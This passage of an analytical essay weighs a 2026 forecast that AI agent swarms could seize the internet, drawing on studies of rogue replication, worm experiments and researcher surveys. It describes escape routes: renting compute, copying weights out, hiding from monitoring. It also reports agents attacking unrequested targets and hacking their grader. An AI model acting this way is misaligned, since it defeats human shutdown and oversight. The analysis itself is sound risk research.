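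METR estimated that such agents would make hundreds of millions of dollars a year if they captured 5 percent of the money taken in one common type of email fraud. After talking to specialists, its researchers thought competent agents could probably hide most of their computers from the authorities.

The population grows if each copy earns more than it costs to run. Suppose a copy costs $2,000 a month and brings in $2,200. Ten copies then have enough left over to pay for an eleventh, so the population grows by 10 percent a month and more than triples in a year. If each copy brings in only $1,800, the population shrinks unless the copies can steal computing power. Similarly, a computer virus spreads if it infects machines faster than they are cleaned. Growth would probably slow as more copies competed for the same victims.

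METR found no decisive barrier to large-scale rogue replication, but it was unsure whether the threat was important because so much has to go wrong. Developers have to lose control of capable agents, and the agents have to seek resources, get them, and then do catastrophic harm. A researcher can find each of these four steps plausible and still doubt that all of them will happen. For illustration, if each step has a 50 percent chance of happening once the earlier ones have, the overall chance is 6 percent. If each has an 80 percent chance, the overall chance is 41 percent. METR published neither figure.

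The last condition seems the hardest to meet. Agents that took 5% of the proceeds of email fraud would be a serious nuisance, but the world already lives with human fraudsters who take far more than that.

People might also release such agents deliberately. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) distinguishes AI worms that people deploy from agents that spread on their own initiative, which face additional barriers, according to the paper. A criminal with an open-weight model doesn't need the model to have its own goals or to escape anyone's control, so deliberate release will probably come first. The paper also reports that past versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety policies listed autonomous replication as an ability that would require safeguards, and that the UK's AI Security Institute tests for self-replication as a precursor to AI systems escaping human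 control.

### Amodei's warning

In a January 2026 essay, Amodei wrote about a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Quartz explained the phrase as millions of AI systems, smarter than Nobel laureates, working together at machine speed. His September warning about the internet, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, was much more specific, giving a period of six to twelve months, a method (a persistent botnet) and a possible cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. He expected the possible damage to keep growing after that if AI became more powerful without the necessary guardrails.

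Amodei gave two reasons for his alarm. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. He also cited the July attack on Hugging Face, in which he thought OpenAI's agents had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective". They attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the program grading them. The damage was minimal, but he argued that a more capable swarm with similar faults could have caused a catastrophe.

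The attack shows that a large group of agents can cooperate in breaking into computers without being told to, but it is weak evidence that they could keep control of millions of computers while the owners tried to remove them. For that, Amodei relied on agents' abilities continuing to grow, and he offered no calculation. If the length of tasks agents can handle keeps doubling every seven months, as METR measured up to 2025, it will be two to three times as long by the end of his period, or more if progress has sped up as he says. Nobody knows whether that is enough to get from one company to the whole internet.

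Sabin noted that the agents were in a hacking test for which OpenAI had switched off its safety classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous requests. This makes the attack less representative of OpenAI's products. The missing filters matter less when judging what an escaped model could do, because a copy running on somebody else's computers wouldn't have them either.

Another objection is to the word "rogue". Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, said in ABC News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026) that the agents "did exactly what they were trained to do" and communicated because they were rewarded for it. He may well be right, but this doesn't answer Omohundro's argument. Omohundro's chess robot also does what its designers trained it to do, and it is dangerous because it pursues an ordinary goal without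 limits.

The amount of damage is informative too. A botnet that stopped the internet from working for long would surely cost more than hundreds of billions of dollars, which is under 1 percent of what the world economy produces in a year. So Amodei probably had in mind something that reaches into every part of the internet and that nobody can remove, while most of the network carries on. It would still be far worse than anything so far. When a faulty update from a security company crashed computers around the world in 2024, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals, the insurance firm Parametrix put the direct loss to America's 500 largest companies at about $5.4 billion. (ABC News, carrying an Associated Press report, gave Amodei's figure as "billions", which makes the warning sound much milder than it was.)

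Amodei didn't explain how the swarm would work. If the AI models stayed in a few data centres and sent orders to simple programs on the hijacked machines, people could stop the planning by shutting down those data centres. If the models ran on the hijacked machines instead, shutting down a few data centres wouldn't stop the planning, but the swarm would need far more powerful machines than most botnets need.

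Some security professionals thought a swarm could do great harm without taking over everything. Rahul Madduluri of the security firm Doppel told Sabin that persistent swarms could cause "many billions in damage today", because agents would only have to compromise a few widely used software suppliers to affect the whole world. Jack Nelson of the software company Ivanti said that thousands of agents making "good enough" decisions very quickly could be disruptive. Both described something closer to a deliberate, repeated version of the 2024 outage than to a takeover.

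### Renting a way out

Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, described to ABC News how an AI agent might escape its developer's control. An AI willing to bend the rules to reach its goal could contact a company that rents out computing power and arrange to run there. The developer could no longer turn it off, and the AI would either pay its own bills or have them paid by someone who didn't know it was there. It could then spread by hacking more hardware or by finding money, such as Bitcoin.

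Renting computers is a plausible route because it looks like normal business. The owner of a hijacked computer may notice that something is wrong, but a rental company expects its machines to be busy with customers' work. Aguirre's conclusion that "they can't unplug you" is too strong, though, because the company can unplug any machine it owns and would do so if it knew the customer was an AI. His argument depends on nobody noticing in time.

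It also covers the copying step only briefly. An agent that rents a computer while its weights stay at OpenAI has not escaped, because OpenAI can still shut it down. To escape, it has to copy its weights out. It could instead install an open-weight model on the rented machine, but then a different and probably weaker AI would be the one running outside OpenAI's control.

### Who gains from the warning

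Amodei runs a company that sells AI, and he gave his warning as the company prepared to sell shares to the public. Saying that a product might soon be able to seize the internet can make it sound valuable. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic chief Dario Amodei says AI industry needs to slow down* (2026) reported that some critics had dismissed earlier warnings as hype meant to generate excitement.

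Others suspect Amodei of wanting rules that would hold back his competitors. In a sequel published on 30 November, after Anthropic's shares had begun trading, he called for laws on frontier AI, including compulsory testing and a waiting period before a much more capable model could help to build its successor. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, claimed that the testing would fall to organisations with financial and personal ties to Anthropic. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the news. The rise suggests that investors did not expect the plan to hurt the company, though one morning's trading is poor evidence of a motive. Parekh also noted that Anthropic had adopted its own 14-day wait, while Amodei wanted the law to require 60 to 90 days.

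In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) summed up his September essay as a three-step plan for slowing down and left out the botnet. The original forecast apparently still stands, and its twelve months end in September 2027.

Some critics think Amodei understates the danger. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained that Anthropic is itself racing towards superintelligence and that Amodei asserts, without argument, that careful companies can make AI safe. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), wanted a ban on any AI too powerful for people to control.

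Amodei acknowledged in September that Anthropic's campaigning had brought accusations of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture, and replied that the company had tried to put caution ahead of speed and profit. Jacob Coxon's account is better evidence of sincerity because he had no reason to flatter Anthropic. Coxon, a researcher, resigned that month and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. NDTV's *AI Swarm Could Take Over Internet In 6 To 12 Months* reported that he wrote that the fear inside the companies was "not a marketing stunt". He said executives tone down their language in public and express more fear in private.

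This makes it more likely that Amodei believes what he wrote, though sincere people also make bad forecasts. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI also publicly backed him, but Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* pointed out that neither had endorsed his whole plan. Altman's and Musk's brief statements were about the pace of development and did not address the forecast about the internet.

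Commercial interest does not reliably predict who believes the warning. Madduluri and Nelson work for companies that sell protection against attacks and benefit from alarm. Notch also works for such a company, but called the idea far-fetched.

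## The case that the internet cannot be taken over this way

Most of the computer scientists who doubt Amodei's warning accept that AI agents can break into computers, but doubt that agents could do it everywhere and keep control of the ones they took over. They argue that the internet is too varied for one attacker to seize, that capable models need hardware few people have, and that a model is too big to move unnoticed. They also blame recent escapes on careless testing.

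### Many networks and no central switch

Vishal Misra told CBS News that the internet has "no central switch to flip and no single operating system to compromise". It joins many separate networks through millions of routers, which come from different manufacturers and run different software. If one route fails, routers can usually send traffic along another.

This variety makes an attack harder. A break-in usually relies on a flaw in a particular product, so it works only on machines that have the product and whose owners haven't fixed the flaw. If each flaw opened 2 percent of the world's devices, with no overlap, an attacker would need 25 flaws to reach half of all devices, and would have to keep finding new flaws as manufacturers fixed the old ones.

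But products from different manufacturers can share a weakness. In 2016 the Mirai botnet hijacked cameras, video recorders and routers of many brands by trying about 60 factory-set usernames and passwords. That October, attackers used it to flood Dyn, a company that helped browsers find websites. For hours, many people could not reach Twitter, Netflix and many other sites, although nobody had broken into those sites. With such cases on record, *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* (Bonifacic, 2026) called the threat from self-copying AI "less novel than it seems".

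Many organisations also depend on the same few suppliers. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike disrupted airlines and hospitals. Microsoft estimated that it crashed 8.5 million machines, less than 1 percent of all Windows computers. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand.

This outage is evidence for both sides. More than 99 percent of Windows computers kept working, as did those running other operating systems, so diversity limited the damage, as Misra would expect. But the computers that crashed were important, and all of them had installed the update from the same trusted supplier. An attacker who controlled that supplier wouldn't need 25 separate flaws. Russian hackers did something similar in 2020 by hiding a back door in an update from the software company SolarWinds, which about 18,000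 customers installed.

More accidents followed in the autumn of 2026. In October, a power failure at one London data centre affected 38 of Google's cloud services and interrupted card payments for Revolut bank customers across Europe, according to CityNews' *The Outage Flu of 2026* (2026). In November, a software bug left more than 80 percent of Microsoft 365's gateway servers unresponsive, according to Protos' *LIVE* (2026). One faulty router in Arkansas led to more than 18,000 flight cancellations, according to *Wave of global tech outages fuels online cyber-attack conspiracy fears* (2026), a summary of a Guardian report.

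Walker (2026), in *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once*, found no evidence that AI-assisted hacking caused the November outages. Liz Fong-Jones, an engineer at the software company Honeycomb, told Walker that the outages were cascading failures, a problem that is decades old. Fong-Jones compared them to a broken traffic light that backs up one junction and then gridlocks the surrounding streets. Microsoft's servers became overloaded in this way as they tried to recover.

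The outage was an accident, so it is an imperfect guide to an attack. Nobody had to find the weak point in Arkansas or get past its defences, which makes an attack look easier than it would be. But the outage may also make recovery look easier, because nobody was working against the repairs. Most of these services were back within about a day, whereas an attacker might break them again.

Misra also said that the internet "was built to survive the loss of any part of it". That resilience protects it against someone trying to destroy it, but less against a botnet, which needs a working network and so benefits from the same resilience.

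### Computing power

In ABC News, John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, called an AI takeover of the internet "completely unrealistic" because today's smartest models need massive data centres just to run. He said very little of the world's computing equipment could host them. He told CBS News that an AI would need human help to get many more of the necessary chips, which are scarce and subject to export restrictions. Kevin Hamlen of the University of Texas at Dallas thought criminals using AI would face the same limit.

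The memory requirements support Thickstun's argument. A model with a trillion weights, stored at 8 bits each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so it would take 13 of them just to hold the model. A model with 30 billion weights, stored at 4 bits each, takes up only 15 gigabytes and fits on a good gaming graphics card.

Researchers at Anthropic have estimated what an AI could do with much cheaper hardware. The Herald's *Anthropic warns of AI 'worms' spreading across smart gadgets* (2026) reports that they based their calculations on Kimwolf, a botnet that had infected more than two million devices at its peak, mostly off-brand Android TV boxes. Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus* reports that a fleet of that size could hold about 133,000 copies of a small model, but would have no more total computing power than about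 40 H100s. At $3 an hour per chip, a criminal could rent the same computing power for less than $3,000 a day.

Each copy would also be very slow. When the researchers split a 26-billion-parameter model across 15 TV boxes, it produced less than half a token a second, according to ynet's *כמו וירוס*. At that speed, a million-token job would take more than 23 days.

These figures are strong evidence against a hidden superintelligence made of television boxes. They are weaker evidence against a persistent nuisance, because a program can be slow and still be hard to remove. The Herald reported that such a worm would be hard to stamp out because it would have no central switch to turn off, which is almost exactly the reason Misra gave for thinking the internet safe. (The estimate is rough, since it uses one past botnet and one type of gadget, and Varun Chandrasekaran of the University of Illinois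 cautioned that nobody had independently verified the work.)

A worm can run its model on only some of the machines it infects. In an experimental worm described by CleverHans, a research group at the University of Toronto, weak devices sent their queries to hijacked computers with graphics chips. This uses scarce hardware much more efficiently, but it also means defenders have fewer machines to find.

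Thickstun's point about human help is partly right. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found in 2025 that leading models were good at obtaining computing power, for example by navigating rental companies' websites, but had trouble installing copies of themselves and keeping access.

Small models are also improving. In tests for Palisade Research's *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, a newer model with 27 billion parameters succeeded in 33 percent of attempts, while an older one with 122 billion succeeded in 6 to 19 percent. The newer model needs less than a quarter of the storage but no less computing per token, because the older one uses only about 10 billion of its parameters at a time. So the result weakens the argument about size more than the argument about computing power.

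### How long a model takes to move

Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive cybersecurity specialist, thinks a large model's network traffic would reveal it. He said in Futurism that sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network after every break-in would be "like walking through a fine china store swinging around a ball and chain".

A byte is 8 bits, so the time in seconds is 8 times the size in megabytes, divided by the connection speed in megabits per second. At 100 megabits a second, the times are:

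| Model | Size | Time to send one copy |
|---|---|---|
| 30 billion parameters at 4 bits each | 15 gigabytes | 20 minutes |
| O'Reilly's example | 100 gigabytes | 2.2 hours |
| A trillion parameters at 8 bits each | 1,000 gigabytes | 22 hours |

In one Palisade test, a 27-billion-parameter model took about 50 minutes for each hop between computers in four countries, according to the news site TokenFeed. Ordinary worms are far smaller and faster. Slammer, a 2003 worm, was 376 bytes long and infected most vulnerable computers within ten minutes.

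A shortage of suitable machines would limit a model's spread long before transfer time did. Even if each copy took 22 hours to make another, one copy would become a million in less than three weeks. But a million copies of the trillion-parameter model would need 13 million H100s.

O'Reilly was more concerned with detection than with speed. A program could send 100 gigabytes over ten days at less than 1 megabit a second, about the rate of a modest video call. A company that checks how much data each machine sends might still notice the total. Most households would not notice a 15-gigabyte transfer, which is about as much data as two hours of film at the highest streaming quality. Home connections often send data more slowly than they receive it, and at 10 megabits a second the 20-minute transfer would take more than three hours. A newly hijacked machine could avoid this delay by downloading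 an open-weight model from a public site, as many people do every day.

O'Reilly's argument works well for the best models inside companies that monitor their networks, but poorly for small models on home devices, which nobody monitors. Those small models are less capable, though, and one small enough to spread easily may not be able to find a way into the next system.

### Badly guarded tests

Some sceptics think people have read too much into the Hugging Face attack, in which the agents were working towards goals that people had set. Misra told the Associated Press that the security of the test environments was "extremely lax" and that no security engineer would have let the system run. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security firm SentinelOne who sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, blamed negligence rather than a super-capable AI going rogue. The replication experiments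 are open to a similar objection, because researchers told the models to copy themselves and gave them deliberately vulnerable targets.

If they are right, ordinary precautions could have prevented the attack, and we can learn little from it about how agents would do against careful defenders. But lax testing at OpenAI explains only how the agents got out. The agents then ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and gained full control of one, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*. Exposed passwords or keys helped them, but a real attacker would look for those too.

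Careless defenders are also common. According to the same ABC News story, Google can strengthen its defences quickly, but small companies, schools, hospitals and water systems may take years to fix their software. The objection is therefore a better argument that the agents had no ambitions of their own than that the damage would stay small.

### A disaster without a takeover

Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, takes a position between the two sides. He told CBS News that his big worry was "some industrial disaster that's caused by an out-of-control AI" rather than a takeover of the whole internet. He said an attack like the one on Hugging Face could happen on a bigger scale, and "it doesn't have to be the whole internet to be a disaster".

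Vardi also thinks an AI could do harm without planning to. An agent told to collect data might break into websites to get data that wasn't otherwise available, and one told to test a system's security might do so by breaking the system. A person would understand that the instructions didn't cover this, but Vardi thinks AI lacks the common sense to see it. Gary Marcus, who is sceptical that agents could paralyse the internet, accepted that they might in theory cut off a region by hacking a power station and shutting it down.

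Most of the sceptics' arguments don't apply to a disaster of this kind. The agent could stay in its owner's data centre, with all the chips it needs, and never copy itself. It would need only one badly protected plant, however varied the rest of the internet was. But people could switch the agent off, so this would be a serious accident rather than a lasting loss of control.

In *AI Threatens the Internet, Not Humanity* (2026), the mathematician and writer Cathy O'Neil argued that AI companies have built a tool that can take down the internet, and our modern way of life with it. She doubts that AI will exterminate people, because the usual stories first require agents that run finance, power grids and weapons flawlessly, and real agents keep making mistakes. Her distinction between breaking the internet and exterminating people is useful because breaking a network takes much less skill than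 running one. An AI that broke the internet might also cut itself off. Microsoft's November outage had a similar effect, cutting some of the connections to OpenAI's and Anthropic's services, according to Protos.

### Where the two sides part

Part of the dispute is about what "taking over the entire internet" means. Misra has good arguments that an AI could not control every network. Amodei wrote of a persistent botnet, which could do enormous damage from a small share of the world's devices, so both could be right.

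The more factual disagreement is about how small a dangerous model can be. Thickstun's argument depends on an AI needing a data centre to keep finding new ways into computers, so it fails if such an AI can run on hardware that many people own. The Free Press Journal's *What Are Self-Replicating AI Worms?* reported that Anthropic's researchers think a fully effective worm on weak devices could become feasible by the end of 2026.

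They also disagree about whether defenders can keep up. Defenders can use the largest models to find flaws, while a worm on stolen hardware may have to use a small one. That should favour defenders, but the flaws they find may still go unfixed on old computers, such as those in a hospital. Experts also told Walker that rushing to update software can itself cause outages.

Finally, they differ on whether people could get rid of a rogue AI once it had begun to spread. Jeffrey Ladish, who directs Palisade Research, warned in Futurism that people will soon have no way to stop one, because it could copy itself onto thousands of machines. O'Reilly thinks defenders would almost certainly catch a large model before it had spread that widely. He may be right about large models even if small ones prove as hard to stop as Ladish warns.

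## What surveys of researchers found, 1972 to 2026

Nearly everyone on record about Amodei's warning was quoted because a journalist chose them. Surveys also reach researchers whom journalists don't quote, and pollsters have asked researchers about intelligent machines since 1972. Most of the questions are about when such machines will arrive. Far fewer are about what would happen afterwards, and hardly any are about who would hold power or whether AI could spread through networks.

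### Two small polls

In 1972 Donald Michie, a British pioneer of AI, polled 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to machine intelligence. He asked how many years it would take for computers to show intelligence "at adult human level". Nobody said five years, 1 percent said ten, 17 percent said twenty, 19 percent said fifty and 25 percent said more than fifty. These figures come from *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), which took them from a graph Michie published in 1973.

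Those figures add up to only 62, so they may be numbers of people rather than percentages. If so, 37 of 62 people expected human-level machines within fifty years, or by about 2022. If they are percentages, only 37 percent did, and the views of 38 percent of the group are unknown.

Michie also asked about the risk of an ultimate "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines. About half of those who answered called it "negligible", most of the others "substantial", and a few "overwhelming". So a good share of specialists already took the idea seriously in 1972. But the words had no numbers attached, so two people who both put the risk at 2 percent could have picked different ones.

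In 2006 the organisers of a conference for the fiftieth anniversary of the Dartmouth workshop polled the participants with wireless voting devices. They included every living member of the original workshop, graduate students on American military research grants and a few theorists. One question was when, at the earliest, machines would be able to "simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence". Of the 123 people who voted, 41 percent chose more than 50 years, 41 percent chose never, and 7 percent thought it could happen within 25 years.

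Only 14 percent of the same audience thought people would never understand the brain's architecture well enough to build a machine simulation of human thought. That was two-thirds lower than the share who had answered "never" to the earlier question that day. Perhaps many of them had balked at the earlier question's phrase "every other aspect", which might include feelings or consciousness.

### Müller and Bostrom's four groups

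Müller and Bostrom sent their questionnaire to four groups in 2012 and 2013, and 170 of the 549 people replied (31 percent). They invented the term "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) because they expected words like "singularity" to put some people off. HLMI only has to do most human professions as well as a typical human. The median respondent gave it a 10 percent chance of existing by 2022, a 50 percent chance by 2040 and a 90 percent chance by 2075. These medians exclude anyone who answered "never", which 16.5 percent of respondents did for the 90 percent date, so the 2075 median overstates how confident respondents were as a whole.

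The groups differed a lot, especially about what would follow HLMI:

| Group | Responses | Even chance of HLMI by | Superintelligence within 2 years of HLMI | Within 30 years of HLMI | Chance of existential catastrophe (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 10% | 60% | 18% |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 15% | 90% | 24% |
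| Greek AI association | 26 of 250 | 2050 | 5% | 55% | 6% |
| 100 most cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 5% | 50% | 8% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2040 | 10% | 75% | 18% |

The most serious criticism of the survey is that two-thirds of the responses came from people who had attended conferences close to the subject that Müller or Bostrom had helped to organise. The overall date of 2040 matches the one given by attendees of the AGI conferences, while the other three groups gave dates from 2048 to 2050. Conference attendees were not always optimistic, though. Müller and Bostrom describe the philosophy group as often critical of big claims about AI, and one of its keynote speakers was Hubert Dreyfus, the field's best-known philosophical critic.

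Dreyfus refused to take part, calling the questionnaire biased and "a waste of time". He said that talk of imminent superintelligence showed no understanding of "the failure of all work in AI". If many people did not take part for that reason, the published dates are too early. Müller and Bostrom tried to check this by sending personal emails to 28 people who had not replied. Only three answered, too few to settle the question, though the two from the most-cited group expected HLMI earlier than their colleagues did.

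The invitation letter probably discouraged sceptics from responding. It said to the most cited authors that the results would appear in Bostrom's forthcoming book, *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, so a sceptic could guess the topic before clicking the link.

### The AI Impacts series

AI Impacts, a research project that Katja Grace leads, tried to avoid this problem. It wrote to everyone it could reach who had recently published at leading AI venues, described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and paid people to answer. It used two conferences in 2016 and 2022, and six venues from 2023. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024. (It also calls the 2024 survey the largest of AI researchers at the time, which can't be right, since the 2023 survey was much larger.)

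In this series, HLMI means machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, without help. Respondents assume that science continues without major disruption. They gave HLMI an even chance of arriving by 2061 in the 2016 survey, by 2060 in the 2022 survey and by 2047 in the 2023 survey. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* first reported the 2022 date as 2059. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian financial news article, reports a date of 2042 for the 2024 survey.

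The expected wait therefore fell from 45 years to 18 in eight years, with about three-quarters of that drop coming after 2022. The forecast date moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022, then by 13 years in little more than a year. ChatGPT came out between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. AI Impacts kept the questions almost identical in 2023 but began inviting authors from four more venues, so the two groups of respondents differed somewhat.

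The most recent forecast, 2042, is already old because researchers answered the survey in December 2024, before they had seen the agents of 2025 and 2026. AI Impacts published the results only in September 2026.

In September and October 2019, Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 researchers with papers at the same two conferences that AI Impacts used (*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2021). The researchers gave an even chance of human-level machines by 2060. This is similar to the 2016 and 2022 results, though the survey set a slightly lower standard, "every or almost every" task, and AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) cautions that Zhang's team reworded many of the questions.

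### How a date depends on the question

AI Impacts asks some respondents when machines will reach HLMI, meaning they could do every task better and more cheaply than people. It asks others when every occupation will be fully automatable, meaning machines could do the whole job better and more cheaply. Both questions are about feasibility, not adoption. Since occupations are made up of tasks, full automation should come no later than HLMI.

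Respondents expected full automation of labor to come decades after high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). In the 2022 survey, they gave full automation a 50% chance by 2164, 104 years after the equivalent date for HLMI. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which reports the 2023 survey, gives 2116, a gap of 69 years. In 2024 the date was 2098, a gap of 56 years. The gap is narrowing, but it is still far larger than the total shift in HLMI dates since 2016.

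Nobody has a good explanation for this conflict. Each respondent sees only one of the two questions, so no individual has to notice it. People who get the occupation question first have to think about particular jobs, such as surgeon or AI researcher, and it may be easier to imagine a machine doing "every task" in the abstract than replacing a surgeon. Some people may also be answering about adoption even though the question tells them not to. A headline could give either 2042 or 2098, with equal justification, as the year researchers expect machines to match people.

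Forecasts also depend on how the question is framed. AI Impacts asks some people for the years by which HLMI has a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of existing, and asks others how likely HLMI is within a fixed number of years, such as ten or twenty. People asked about fixed years tend to give answers that imply later dates.

AI Impacts then has to turn these answers into one date. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that each person gives only three pairs of a year and a probability, so the analyst must fit a smooth curve through them and then combine everyone's curves. Both steps require judgement. AI Impacts averages the probabilities for each year. Suppose three researchers put the chance of HLMI by 2047 at 80, 60 and 10 percent. The average is 50 percent, so the combined date is 2047, even though two of the three think HLMI will probably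 have arrived by then. A minority of very doubtful respondents can therefore push back the published date, which people often call a median even though it isn't the middle answer.

### The panel that expects AGI in 2050

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys the same people every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the experts as computer scientists, economists and technologists. The Institute also asks members of the public the same questions. In June 2026 it reported a median forecast date for AGI of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. The Institute counts a system as AGI only if it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation.

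These dates assume that, before 2100, most of the panel will agree that AGI exists. The median expert gave that an 80 percent chance. Without the assumption, the 50 percent chance of AGI by 2050 falls to roughly 40 percent (0.8 × 0.5), so the year by which these experts think AGI is more likely than not must be later than 2050.

The Institute described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030, and asked panellists what share of the panel would eventually choose each one as the best match for what had happened. The average answer for the rapid scenario was 23 percent. This is the panel's best-known number, and people often quote it as a 23 percent chance of rapid progress. It can't be read that way, because an expert who feels certain that progress will be moderate would still answer 23 percent if they expected that share of their colleagues to call it rapid. An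 expert who sees a 23 percent chance that progress will be so obviously rapid that everyone agrees would give the same answer.

The panel's date for AGI is later than AI Impacts' date for HLMI. This is odd, because the panel answered more than a year afterwards and its AGI should be easier to build, since it does not have to do physical work. The most likely reason is that the panel includes economists and other people who don't build AI. The requirement that most panellists agree may also add a few years, because people could argue for a long time about whether AGI has arrived.

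A quick poll in October 2026 produced forecasts at the other extreme. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report, the technology site Cybernews asked 103 people who had published or contributed to AI papers. Twenty-two percent said that AGI already existed, 24 percent expected it within two years and 19 percent in three to five years. The median answer was therefore around 2030, though the sample was small and included people whose only work was a preprint. The poll defined AGI as performing a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, which is easier than beating the top tenth of every profession.

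| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | What machines must do | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michie, 1972 | 67 | unknown | match adult human intelligence | 37 people, or 37 percent, said within 50 years |
| Dartmouth anniversary, 2006 | 123 | live vote | simulate every aspect of human intelligence | 82% said over 50 years or never |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 | 31% | do most professions as well as a typical human | even chance by 2040 |
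| AI Impacts, 2016 | 352 | 21% | do every task better and more cheaply | even chance by 2061 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | 524 | 17% | do every or almost every human task | even chance by 2060 |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 738 | 17% | as in 2016 | even chance by 2060 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | as in 2016 | even chance by 2047 |
| AI Impacts, 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | as in 2016 | even chance by 2042 |
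| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | standing panel | not applicable | beat the 90th-percentile professional at all mainly non-physical work | even chance by 2050, if before 2100 |
| Cybernews, October 2026 | 103 | unknown | do a wide range of intellectual tasks as well as a well-trained person | middle answer about 2030 |

The AI Impacts series is the strongest evidence in this table that researchers really changed their minds, because its questions stayed the same. Comparing dates from different pollsters is much riskier.

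### Would an intelligence explosion follow?

Müller and Bostrom asked how likely it was that machines whose ability "greatly surpasses the performance of every human in most professions" would exist within two years of HLMI, and within thirty years. The median answers were 10 percent and 75 percent. They concluded that experts expect superintelligence within thirty years of HLMI. However, the median thirty-year estimate was only 50 percent among the hundred most cited authors, and respondents from the AGI conferences, whose median was 90 percent, raised the overall figure considerably.

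They also took the 10 percent as a low probability for a "fast takeoff", although a takeoff of two years would be moderate by Bostrom's definition. Only Kruel, in his interviews, asked researchers about takeoffs lasting hours or days. The large surveys therefore can't show how many researchers believe in the sudden takeoff that Vinge and Yudkowsky described.

In 2016 AI Impacts asked researchers a similar question about the two years after HLMI and got the same median, 10 percent. It also asked them to judge the argument for an intelligence explosion, which holds that once AI systems do nearly all research, the feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. About three in ten thought the argument was probably right, and about half thought it was probably wrong.

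For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. The researchers agreed that AI could in principle improve itself repeatedly, but disagreed about when this might happen. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at leading AI companies. Company researchers may know more because they can see unreleased models, or they may have absorbed beliefs common where they work, but 25 interviews aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

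By October 2026, a quarter of respondents to the Cybernews poll thought AI could already help build a better version of itself, which could then repeat the process with little human help. Another 21 percent expected this within two years, and 35 percent thought it would take between three and 25 years.

### Extinction and loss of control

In the most quoted question of the AI Impacts surveys, researchers estimate the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". This would include a world in which everybody survives but machines permanently make all the important decisions, so the answers are not estimates of the probability of extinction alone.

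In 2023 the median answer was 5 percent. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, examined the spread of the 1,321 answers. The mean was 16.2 percent, more than three times the median, because some people gave very high numbers. Even without the highest and lowest twentieth, the answers ranged from 0 to 70 percent. The median is therefore a poor summary of what researchers think, since most of them gave a different answer and they disagreed widely.

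AI Impacts gave other respondents a version that named a cause, people's inability to control advanced AI systems, and their median answer was 10 percent. The two medians are inconsistent, because extinction through loss of control can't be more likely than extinction from AI in general. AI Impacts assigned the versions at random, so the difference probably comes from the wording. Naming a cause makes the disaster easier to picture. A shift from 5 to 10 percent may therefore mean very little.

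This matters for the 2024 survey, in which the median for the general question rose from 5 to 10 percent. Portfolio reports that across all versions of the question, 51 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance and 26 percent gave at least 25 percent. The mean rose much less, from 16.2 to 18.3 percent. More than ten years earlier, Müller and Bostrom's respondents had given a mean chance of 18 percent to an "existential catastrophe", though they were answering a different question. So the evidence that researchers have become much more worried is weak.

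AI Impacts also asks a milder question, about the long-run effect of HLMI. The worst of the several outcomes it lists is "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)", and the median probability respondents gave it was 5 percent in both 2016 and 2022. Zhang's team got 2 percent from a similar question. In 2023, 68 percent of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, though many of them still gave extinction a chance of 5 percent or more.

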